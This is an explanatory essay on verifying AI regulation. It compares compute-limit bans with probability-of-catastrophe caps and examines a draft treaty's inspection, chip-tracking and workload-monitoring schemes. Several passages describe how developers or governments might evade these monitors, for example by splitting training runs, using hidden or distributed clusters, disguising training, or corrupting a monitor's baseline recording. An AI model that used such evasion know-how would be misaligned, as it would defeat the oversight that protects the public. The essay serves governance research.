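# Verifying Compliance with AI Rules: Bans on Conduct and Caps on the Probability of Catastrophe

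## Two kinds of rule and what compliance with each means

In the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), verification means that someone other than the regulated party establishes whether that party has complied with a rule. It matters most for rules meant to prevent a catastrophe, such as an AI system helping terrorists build a biological weapon or escaping human control. Many current proposals concern superintelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that would outperform every human at most intellectual work. A government can write a rule to prevent such a catastrophe in two ways. A conduct ban forbids a described act, regardless of its actual risk. A probability cap allows an activity only if its estimated probability of catastrophe, per year or per system, is below a stated number. For either kind of rule, an outsider needs to know what evidence would show compliance or violation.

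The law on nuclear materials includes a familiar ban on conduct. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. In a 2025 debate, transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he said that he may not start plutonium research in his laboratory, however careful he promises to be. An inspector who finds plutonium there does not have to estimate how likely an accident was. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, proposes this kind of ban for AI in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. He would have governments set a hard limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on the computation that goes into any AI model's output. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total measures the size of a training run, the long computation that produces a model. He would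 also limit how fast a model may run to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A developer that exceeded either limit would be in breach even if its model proved harmless.

Aviation has long used a probability cap. In the United States, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). The paper also cites British nuclear limits, which treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants a similar cap for AI. In a December 2025 interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he starts from an acceptable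 nuclear meltdown risk of one in ten million per year and argues that the acceptable chance of human extinction must therefore lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

### Prescriptive and performance-based rules

Scholars of regulation had worked out most of this distinction before anyone applied it to AI. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003), a workshop summary, separates prescriptive rules, which state what a firm must do, from performance-based rules, which set an outcome and let the firm choose how to achieve it. An order to install a particular type of valve is prescriptive, while a limit on sulphur dioxide emissions is performance-based. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart. A US court, in an opinion that the Mercatus Center quotes, saw little difference between requiring that a driver be able to see in the dark and requiring that a vehicle have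 lights.

In *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2019), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, later presented a fuller scheme from a National Academies study. It classifies rules by whether they command means or ends, and by whether they address one link in the chain of causes or the ultimate problem. A ceiling on computation commands a means at a single link. A probability cap is harder to classify. It commands an end, avoiding the catastrophe itself, which puts it close to general duties such as the duty to avoid a transport accident. The known weakness of those duties is that the penalty comes only after the event. A cap is meant to avoid this by judging the developer beforehand, when only a prediction of the outcome can be examined.

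Much then depends on how the regulator measures performance. A continuous monitor in a smokestack measures emissions directly, and participants at the Washington workshop expected fewer problems with performance rules of this kind. A rare catastrophe can't be metered, so someone has to predict it with a model, and Coglianese and Nash describe several problems with doing so. So many factors contribute to a rare event that no model covers every scenario, and modellers have to make assumptions about matters such as how people react to a fire alarm. One workshop participant warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm interprets its own models and data as showing that its plans are safe, when a disinterested reader would find problems. As the model grows more complex, fewer people can check it, and the government may come to rely on consultants or accept the firm's own analysis.

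A record free of catastrophes is weak evidence that a developer is complying with a cap. Suppose the cap is one in 100 million per year and a developer's true risk is one in 1,000 per year, which is 100,000 times too high. That developer still has a 99 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe (0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990). A developer exactly at the cap has a 99.99999 per cent chance. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore favour compliance over this violation by a factor of only about 1.01. A catastrophe would be far stronger evidence, but it would come too late to prevent the harm, and nobody would survive an extinction to use the evidence.

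Firms can evade a performance rule even when the performance is measurable. Coglianese recalls in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) that Volkswagen evaded US limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years, although instruments can detect those gases. He also describes firms "teaching to the test", meeting the letter of a standard at the expense of its purpose. Koessler and colleagues expect a similar temptation in AI, where a cap would reward developers for producing artificially low estimates. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Coglianese argues that performance rules work worst when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor the performance. All three are difficult under a cap on the probability of AI catastrophe.

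Prescriptive rules have weaknesses too. Some workshop participants called them a "fig leaf" because a regulator may enforce one for years without knowing how much safety it provides. The evidence on either side is also thin. Coglianese and Nash searched for systematic studies comparing performance standards with other kinds of rule and found none, and sixteen years later Coglianese still reported a shortage. General arguments for or against each design rest mostly on reasoning and on single episodes like Volkswagen's.

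### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

A verifier can miss a violation, or it can accuse a party that complied. Under the 10²⁷ FLOP limit, it misses a violation if a developer performs three times that amount of computation in a facility that no inspector knows about. It makes a false accusation if it wrongly adds together the computation of two separate models and charges their developer with a single run above the limit. In both cases the developer either exceeded the limit or did not, and someone with better access could establish which. The quality of the system depends on its detection probability, which is the chance that it notices a violation of a given size within a given time, and on its rate of false alarms. A verifier that reacts to weaker signals catches more violations but also accuses more developers who complied.

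Under a probability cap, a verifier misses a violation by accepting an estimate below the limit for a system whose real risk is above it, and makes a false accusation by rejecting a developer whose system was within the limit. Later inspection will rarely reveal either error, because a probability leaves no record comparable to a log of chip use. It is also unclear what "real" risk means for an event that has never occurred. Much of any such estimate reflects epistemic uncertainty, which is the assessor's lack of knowledge rather than chance in the process itself. Two competent assessors could therefore put the same system on opposite sides of the limit without either making a mistake that the other could identify.

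Compliance with a cap is usually uncertain, so it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof. Coglianese lists this burden among the features that vary from one performance rule to another. If the regulator must prove a violation, many violations will go uncorrected. Tegmark puts the burden on the companies. A company that cannot make a convincing case is refused and may reapply when it can. This reduces the number of missed violations but also turns away some systems that were safe enough.

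Tegmark's opponent in the debate, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, objected that nobody can prove a negative. Ball argued that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for affirmative statements about subsystems, down to the chemistry of the turbines, rather than proof that its plane will not crash. Tegmark accepted the description but replied that the government wants to know the high-level figure, how many hours an aircraft flies on average before a failure. The one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft supports him on that point, but it applies to machines whose parts engineers can test separately. Ball's deeper doubt was whether anyone could make comparable statements about a technology as general as AI. That doubt seems to me harder to answer, and Tegmark's analogies with drugs and reactors do not answer it.

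A verifier can also correctly find that a rule was followed, and the harm can still happen. New Zealand's building standards set requirements for durability and stability but not for weatherproofing. Builders met them with cheaper materials that did not keep out the rain, and as many as tens of thousands of homes rotted, according to a study that Bennear and Coglianese discuss in The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*. Similarly, a developer could obey a computation limit and still build a dangerous model. *Keep the Future Human* concedes that computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The limit applies to computation, which is easier to observe than the risk it is meant to control.

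### Who proposes which rule

Russell and Tegmark are prominent advocates of numeric standards. In remarks to NDTV in 2026, Russell asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". In the 2025 interview he also called present AI systems 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. The article quotes that remark alongside company leaders' estimates of the probability of catastrophe, including 25 per cent from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and 10 per cent from Sundar Pichai of Google. Those estimates are given without a time period. Russell's multiple implies a present risk of about one in 1,000 per year, equivalent to a 10 per cent risk spread over a century. A law would have to state the period, since the choice can change a developer's result by a factor of a hundred.

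Tegmark wants AI firms to meet quantitative standards, as companies that build nuclear reactors do. In The Cognitive Revolution's transcript, he says the law requires such a company to calculate the risk of a meltdown and show that it is "less than one in 10,000 years" before it may start building. Koessler and colleagues note that US nuclear regulators use risk thresholds less directly, to determine which safety measures are adequate. Tegmark and Russell both describe the acceptable chance of a meltdown, but Tegmark's figure is a thousand times higher than Russell's one in ten million.

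Earlier in 2025, Tegmark and three of his students had proposed that firms calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* recounts that the name comes from the physicist Arthur Compton, who said he had approved the first atomic bomb test after putting the odds of a runaway fusion reaction at slightly less than one in three million. PC Gamer reported that Tegmark's own calculation for a highly advanced AI was 90 per cent. When the debate's host pressed Ball for his probability of doom, he said 0.01 per cent, and later wrote that he had made the figure up on the spot. Spread over a century, that figure is still a hundred times higher than the looser end of Russell's range. Taken at face value, a cap at Russell's level would therefore stop development on the sceptic Ball's estimate as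 well as on Tegmark's.

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues favoured risk thresholds in principle but judged AI risk estimates too unreliable to settle decisions. They advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which further safeguards become necessary, and to use risk estimates to help set those thresholds.

Supporters of a cap can also support a ban. Tegmark's institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, and Russell signed it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text, which would forbid anyone to develop superintelligence until most scientists agree that this "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety described the statement in its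 newsletter. Russell said when he signed that this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Tegmark went further in the debate, saying that a law need not define superintelligence at all if it names the harms that society will not accept and makes companies show that those harms are small enough. Ball called this a licensing regime, and Tegmark agreed.

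Other campaigners put prohibition first. Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on existential risks from AI, argued for a ban on superintelligence at an event for Yale students (Pierre, 2026, *AI Safety Expert Argues Superintelligence Should be Banned*). MIRI has also drafted an international agreement to bring one about. The campaign group ControlAI makes the same demand in *Superintelligent AI*. In September 2026 its head, Andrea Miotti, urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot (Miotti, 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

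Legislators took up the idea that same month. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, but the government does not support the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban, and a pause on the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy such systems. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), their bill covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

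These are conduct bans in form, but an inspector could not apply them as they stand. Deciding whether a system exceeds human cognitive ability requires a judgement about capability, and deciding whether it could destroy humanity is close to deciding whether it complies with a probability cap. Ball's main objection to the Statement was similar. He expected that by about 2030 a system would have largely solved mathematics and would reason about law better than any person, without posing the dangers that worry Tegmark. He thought a ban based on a statutory definition of superintelligence would probably forbid such a system.

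In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes defining prohibited development as precisely as possible and basing the ban on computation, because outsiders can count it. He leaves the harder judgements to a licensing system alongside the limit on computation. Licensing would require developers of the most capable permitted systems to give quantitative guarantees of safety and controllability before they begin. To check whether a developer has broken the ban, an inspector would have to establish how many operations its chips performed.

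## How a limit on AI training would be checked

An inspector cannot tell how many operations a chip has performed by looking at it, so the total has to be worked out from how many chips a developer has, how long they ran, how fast they worked, and whether they were training a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, describes how governments might collect those facts. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country could refuse. Smaller runs would need no approval. A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement.

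The main limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, is a thousand times lower than the one Aguirre proposes, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it in training by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues do not expect models trained at that scale with 2025 methods to be dangerous, but they chose a low limit to leave a margin in case the methods improve. However, a lower limit makes violations harder to detect, because they can involve smaller training runs.

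### Counting the operations

Before a training run above 10²² FLOP, the developer's government would give the coalition's technical body the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. An inspector can check the estimate by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran and the operations per second each sustained.

Nvidia's H100, the AI chip that the draft uses as its unit of computing capacity, performs 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second at about 40 per cent of its rated 16-bit speed. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 290,000 chip-days, which 10,000 chips can complete in 29 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site draws 14 megawatts. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a tenth of the chip-days, so the developer can use 1,000 chips for 29 days or all 10,000 for 2.9 days.

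| Training run | Chip-days | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft's limit) | 29,000 | 1,000 | 1.4 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290,000 | 10,000 | 14 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre's limit) | 29 million | 1 million | 1,400 MW |

The speed is the least certain number in this calculation. A chip performs more operations per second when it stores each number in fewer bits. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and a speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 2.5 times the figure used here. A verifier who knew the number of chips and the dates, but assumed the slower speed, would record 10²⁵ FLOP for a run that used 2.5×10²⁵. Assuming the fastest plausible speed avoids that error but leads to more false accusations. The draft does prevent a developer from shrinking the total by changing the number format, because it counts either the operations performed or their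 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

A developer could also try to evade the limits by splitting a run. The limits apply to each run, and the draft treats later training of an existing model as a separate run. The developer could argue that a hundred or so successive stages, each just under 10²² FLOP, needed no approval, so inspectors would need a rule for adding up the compute used across stages.

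This arithmetic requires no new technology, but the verifier relies on the developer's own figures until someone has found the chips and established what they were used for.

### Finding the chips

The search can start with sales records, because few companies make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced processors, and only ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make them. Two or three firms dominate the supply of the special memory these chips use. A verifier can use records from these companies and from server makers to learn who bought how many chips, and compare that with what governments declare. Under the draft, each government would have 120 days to submit a register of its chip clusters, listing locations, quantities, serial numbers where available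 and the connections between chips. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

Declarations and sales records will not reveal chips that a government or a smuggler has hidden. Scher and colleagues think it likely that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 H100s, gathered in one place, could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days at the speed assumed above.

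A verifier can also look for the data centres themselves. Large ones have substations, transmission lines and a heat signature that satellites can pick up. Inspectors could visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of electricity, to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They rate power monitoring as very useful to foreign verifiers at 10,000 chips but of no use at 1,000, where they rate satellite images as only somewhat useful.

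A larger training run is easier to detect. Finishing 10²⁵ FLOP in a month requires a site of about the smallest size that these methods can reliably find, whereas 10²⁴ FLOP in a month requires only 1,000 chips and 1.4 megawatts. A developer could hide the larger run at a 1,000-chip site, but would have to keep it secret for 290 days. The ratings of these detection methods are judgements made in the draft, not results from a trial search.

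*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates tracking chips as more reliable than locating data centers, partly because developers are learning to spread a single training run over several sites, none of which needs to be conspicuous. It also considers chips that report their own location. Such a chip would answer signals from servers at known locations, and the delay in its reply would show the farthest it could be from each server. The method reveals only a rough position, which owners may prefer to an on-site inspection. But anyone who extracted the chip's cryptographic key could make another device answer in its place, and current chips are not secure enough to prevent that extraction.

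Scher and colleagues would have authorities search first for the clusters that could break the rule soonest. At their assumed speed, 1,000 chips need 11.7 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so authorities are to register clusters of that size by day 10. A hundred chips need 117 days, so their deadline is day 100. The smallest clusters that the draft covers need about two years, and their deadline is also about two years. This schedule is hard to reconcile with the treaty text, which requires every covered cluster to be registered within 120 days. It also doesn't work for the largest sites, since 100,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in under three hours. Governments would need to find those sites and have inspectors ready to enter them before the agreement took effect.

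### Leaving out hardware too small to matter

Inspectors could not visit every computer with a graphics chip, so the draft exempts any cluster with no more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed in the draft, 16 chips can reach the 10²² FLOP threshold in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. At the slower speed in the example above, they would need almost five years. Few hobbyists own anything so expensive, so the exemption spares most of them, and it might leave the verifier with a manageable list of sites. Scher and colleagues expect even this limit to be hard to enforce, and say it might have to fall to eight chips.

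The exemption is weak because small clusters can work together. Sixty-three sites with 16 chips each could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, if their connections let them cooperate efficiently. The draft forbids this by counting chips that share a job as one cluster, wherever they are, but an inspector at any single site would find only exempt hardware. Scher and Thiergart raised the same concern about much larger sites, with around 5,000 chips each, and concluded that a verifier facing a determined government might have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

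Better training methods would also let exempt clusters train more capable models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same limit on capability, the largest exempt cluster would have to shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. The draft therefore also restricts research on training methods, which is harder to observe than a building full of chips.

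### Inspecting the sites

Inspectors could start work almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart describe them visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. The draft cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. A verifier can use such measures to confirm that the registered chips exist and have not been moved. But inspectors need access to buildings whose owners have secrets to protect, and the visits reveal little about what the chips are computing.

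The draft provides for challenge inspections of undeclared sites. A government that suspects another country can ask the coalition's Executive Council for one. If the council agrees, that country must admit a team within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. A country can refuse more than 20 of these inspections a year and can object to individual inspectors.

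Twenty-four hours is enough time to stop a training run and delete the files, but probably not to remove thousands of chips unseen. A challenge inspection is therefore better at finding undeclared hardware, which is itself a violation, than at proving what the hardware was used for.

The voting rule is a more serious problem. The council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having each country verify the other's compliance itself, using its own intelligence services and full access to the technical body's data. But neither would have a right to enter a suspected site in the other country without that country's consent.

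### Establishing what the chips did

The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one (inference), so verifying an agreement that allows inference but bans large training runs requires telling the two apart. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the verifier must confirm both that declared work is what the operator says it is and that no undeclared work is taking place, whether in known data centres or hidden ones.

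In compute accounting, the operator of a known data centre keeps a register of every job and the chip-hours it used. The verifier tests whether the entries are true, then whether the remaining hours would be enough for a forbidden run. A site with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use almost all of them, so the operator would have to falsify nearly the whole register to hide it. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use less than a tenth.

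In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the register is a company database in which each entry gives the type of work, the user, the type of chip and the hours. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but they argue that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. At a site with 10,000 chips, an error of that size would leave 18,000 chip-days a month unaccounted for, enough for about 6×10²³ FLOP. One month's missing time would fall under the draft's limit, but two months' would exceed it. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same percentage would hide six forbidden runs every month. Because the limit is fixed while the error grows with the size of the site, an accounting system that is good enough for a small data centre may be useless for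 a large one.

A verifier can test an entry by re-running part of the declared job and comparing the results. This needs a computer that both sides trust, since the job may contain a company's model or a government's data. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". The results may also differ slightly for innocent reasons, so the verifier has to decide how large a difference is suspicious. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers also still need a way to detect code and data that an operator has designed to pass these partial re-runs.

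Devices outside the chips can supply evidence that does not depend on the operator's register. A network tap copies the data passing between chips, so a verifier can look for traffic that does not fit the declared job. Sensors that measure power use can show whether the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to classify jobs by power use if a government was trying to disguise them.

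A recent experiment is somewhat more encouraging. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) put a coil around the supply cable of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual kind of AI chip, and recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip trained models, ran inference or stood idle. He then fitted a statistical model to the permitted work alone, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows containing training, including training he had disguised in five ways. When he alternated hidden training with declared inference, the model detected all 188 episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds.

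Kimpson also measured false alarms, and found one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. A single alarm is a weak basis for extrapolation, but at that rate 10,000 chips with separate monitors would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so a verifier would need a way to combine the signals. The method also depends on an initial recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and miss it afterwards. Someone would have to supervise the recording, probably with access to the code. A state laboratory would also have years to devise new ways of disguising training.

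A verifier could instead make large training runs impractical. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large numerical updates, whereas a chip that answers questions sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer questions normally, but the groups could not efficiently train a model together. They believe this needs only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

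How well slow connections between groups of chips enforce a training limit depends on where the limit is set. At the speed assumed earlier, one group of 128 chips working alone would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but only about 226 days to reach 10²⁴. At the faster speed in MIRI's draft, it would reach 10²⁴ in about three months. Slow connections alone could therefore enforce a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP quite well, but the draft's own limit of 10²⁴ would require smaller groups or a second method.

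The most detailed information would come from inside the chip. Built-in security features could keep a tamper-resistant log of the chip's work, and Baker and colleagues expect these features to eventually leave the smallest margin of error. They also describe severe security problems, such as suppliers that one side does not trust, and warn that owners may have to replace existing chips. An intermediate option is to attach a secure processor next to the chip. It could save copies of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared job, and destroy the chip if anyone tampered with the enclosure.

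### Three designs and how soon they could work

Scher and Thiergart list methods for use against a well-resourced government and judge that the vast majority need years of research first. The exceptions include physical inspections, limits on connections between chips, and one version of the secure processor, which engineers could probably design and test in less than two years and then fit to existing chips. For secure monitoring built into chips, MIRI's draft relies on a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that ideal solutions would take two to five years and that weaker but possibly workable versions could be available within months. The draft reports no significant progress a year later and so does not shorten the estimate.

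Baker and colleagues arrange the methods in six layers. Three are technical and use features inside chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. In principle, a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. The human layers need little preparation, but how well they work is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Cheaters will probably still be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

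The description of the layers as "largely independent" seems too generous for the human ones, because a small, loyal team that produced no whistleblower would probably also get through its interviews. The design covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips for 29 days would fall outside its scope.

The third design, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and researchers at about 20 other institutions. It starts from pessimistic assumptions to make a harder test of whether verification could succeed. The three designs have much in common, but their agreement is weaker evidence because some of the same organizations worked on more than one of them. MIRI's staff wrote the draft agreement and contributed to the Oxford report, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute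 worked on the Oxford report and the six-layer design.

By 2026, prototypes of some of the equipment existed. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), in TIME, describes the people building it as a small group of engineers. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the firm Amodo, the company was making a pilot system that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and re-runs their work. Amodo was also working on power analysis and on ways to wipe a chip's memory. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed such methods at a meeting summarised in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) by FAR.AI, one of the organisers.

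Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a cryptographic system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced a given response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help to verify rules on the pace of AI development. They would be very strong evidence about the inference a company declares, but they could not show that other chips in the same building were idle, so a verifier would still need sensors or accounts for those chips.

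The draft has a crude alternative for when the technical methods are not ready. If the technical body cannot satisfy itself that chips are doing permitted work, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey of the field by a self-described non-expert, similarly concludes that a pause agreed in December 2026 would probably have meant closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that the new tools would allow the centres to reopen. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every plan short of switching off the chips needs audited reports of how companies use them. A ban can therefore be checked at known sites even if the technology is immature, but permitted work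 must stop along with forbidden work.

A government could also reopen data centres for inference alone. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes growing interest in this approach among specialists but warns against relying on it alone. Checking that chips run only approved models is arguably easier than checking that training stays below a FLOP limit, but an inference-only rule would stop all training on the monitored chips. MIRI's draft permits supervised training up to 10²⁴ FLOP, so it needs the harder kind of check.

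### What happens after a suspected breach

A government that suspects a violation would first notify the other government and the coalition. The accused government must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can examine the evidence and order a challenge inspection, which can take up to another day to begin. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls protective actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres.

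These deadlines are meant to be fast, and the explanation is due in half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, but they are still too slow for a small run. Ten thousand chips can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.9 days, so the accused could finish training before its explanation was due. Continuous monitoring might let inspectors notice a run in time at a declared site, but at a hidden site the procedure would usually begin after the model had been trained. The low limit helps because, if a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not yet dangerous, as the paper predicts, governments would still have time to act before the offender trained a larger one.

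The draft also lets a single government take protective action without waiting for the council if it has "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. Unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to develop superintelligence. The text does not define how strong the evidence must be. The council would review whether the action was necessary and proportionate, but a government could already have bombed a data centre because of a false alarm.

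## What a ban on training or research leaves unobserved

An inspector can confirm that no training run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, but the amount of computation used is only a rough guide to how dangerous the resulting models are. It becomes a worse guide each year because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

### Better algorithms and a fixed limit

Researchers measure this progress by finding newer models that match older ones and comparing the computation each needed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) selects the models that reached a given level of estimated ability with less computation than any before them. It also measures how much ability rose among models trained with similar amounts of computation. Such restrictions leave few models to compare, which may be one reason estimates differ so much. A 2024 estimate, discussed in *On the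 Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), is that efficiency doubles every eight months, so the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 2.83 a year. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites estimates ranging from a factor of three to a factor of 60.

This difference greatly affects how long a fixed limit would work. Suppose that training a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP today, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A developer could train an equally dangerous model within the limit after 6.3 years if the computation required falls threefold each year, or after 20 months if it falls 60-fold each year. To keep up with the faster rate, the draft's exemption for clusters of 16 chips would have to shrink to less than one chip within about eight months. Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI, expects limits on computation to become unworkable if a single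 consumer graphics chip is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Governments can lower the limit as algorithms improve, but deciding how far and how soon requires forecasting what a developer could build next year with 10²⁴ FLOP and how dangerous it would be. Under a conduct ban, whoever sets the limit makes this judgement, so the inspector doesn't have to.

A limit on computation might also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that much of the measured progress may come from growing computing budgets, which rose 4.1-fold a year for notable models, and less from steady new ideas. If some improvements pay off mainly in very large training runs, developers confined to small runs would gain less from them than the measured rates suggest.

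Measuring training computation also misses capability gained after training. Barnett points out that current "reasoning" models become more capable when they run for longer, which adds nothing to the training total. A mistake in setting the limit would be hard to undo. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. The largest openly available models fit in about one terabyte of storage, so a government that deleted a dangerous model could hardly prove to a rival that no copy survived.

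### Turning "superintelligence" into acts

Legislators could try to avoid these problems by banning the dangerous result itself, however much computation it took. The bills in London and Washington come close to this. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, an essay by a lawyer who has worked for technology companies, describes the difficulty with banning artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, in this way. If the law defines AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction, the lawyer argues, it cannot take effect until the extinction has happened, when nobody is left to enforce it.

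That slightly overstates the case. A court could ask beforehand whether a system "could lead to" extinction, but it would then be judging a probability, as it would under a cap.

The lawyer proposes forbidding the steps that make the outcome possible and holding companies liable for taking them, regardless of intent. European data protection law, for example, already lets a regulator fine a company for inadequate security even if nobody has broken in. Precision matters more here than in ordinary law, where society survives a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter. The lawyer also expects companies to follow the letter of a vague ban while defeating most of its purpose, as multinationals do with tax law. The European Union's AI Act is a further warning, because it forbids companies to sell or use certain systems but not to build them internally.

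One reader of the essay objected that most serious proposals already define the ban by computation or chips, and the lawyer conceded that the original claim was probably too broad. Another preferred to start with an overly broad definition and narrow it as knowledge improves, because waiting for an exact definition uses up the time in which a ban could still work.

A third reader noted that a ban with a vague name can have a specific text, as the US assault weapons ban did when it listed particular models and features. But, as someone else replied, many of those features were largely cosmetic, and more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. The third reader wanted the leaders of the United States and China to publish a list of forbidden acts and to add that any unlisted route to superintelligence is forbidden too. Such a clause would close loopholes, but inspectors could not check compliance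 with it because they would not know which unlisted acts to look for.

Responses to the Substack version of *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* show the same tension. One campaigner proposed banning the training of any model that has more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or is expected to score above 86 per cent on a standard knowledge test. An inspector can count parameters and FLOP, but the expected score is a prediction. The campaigner admitted that these limits might be far too strict or far too loose.

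An unclear rule would give rival governments an excuse to reject each other's accusations, because no trusted authority has the last word between them. A reader in Tokyo defended vagueness, describing how Japan's tax authority leaves the limits of its rules unclear and penalises companies that exploit loopholes in bad faith. That may work where such an authority exists.

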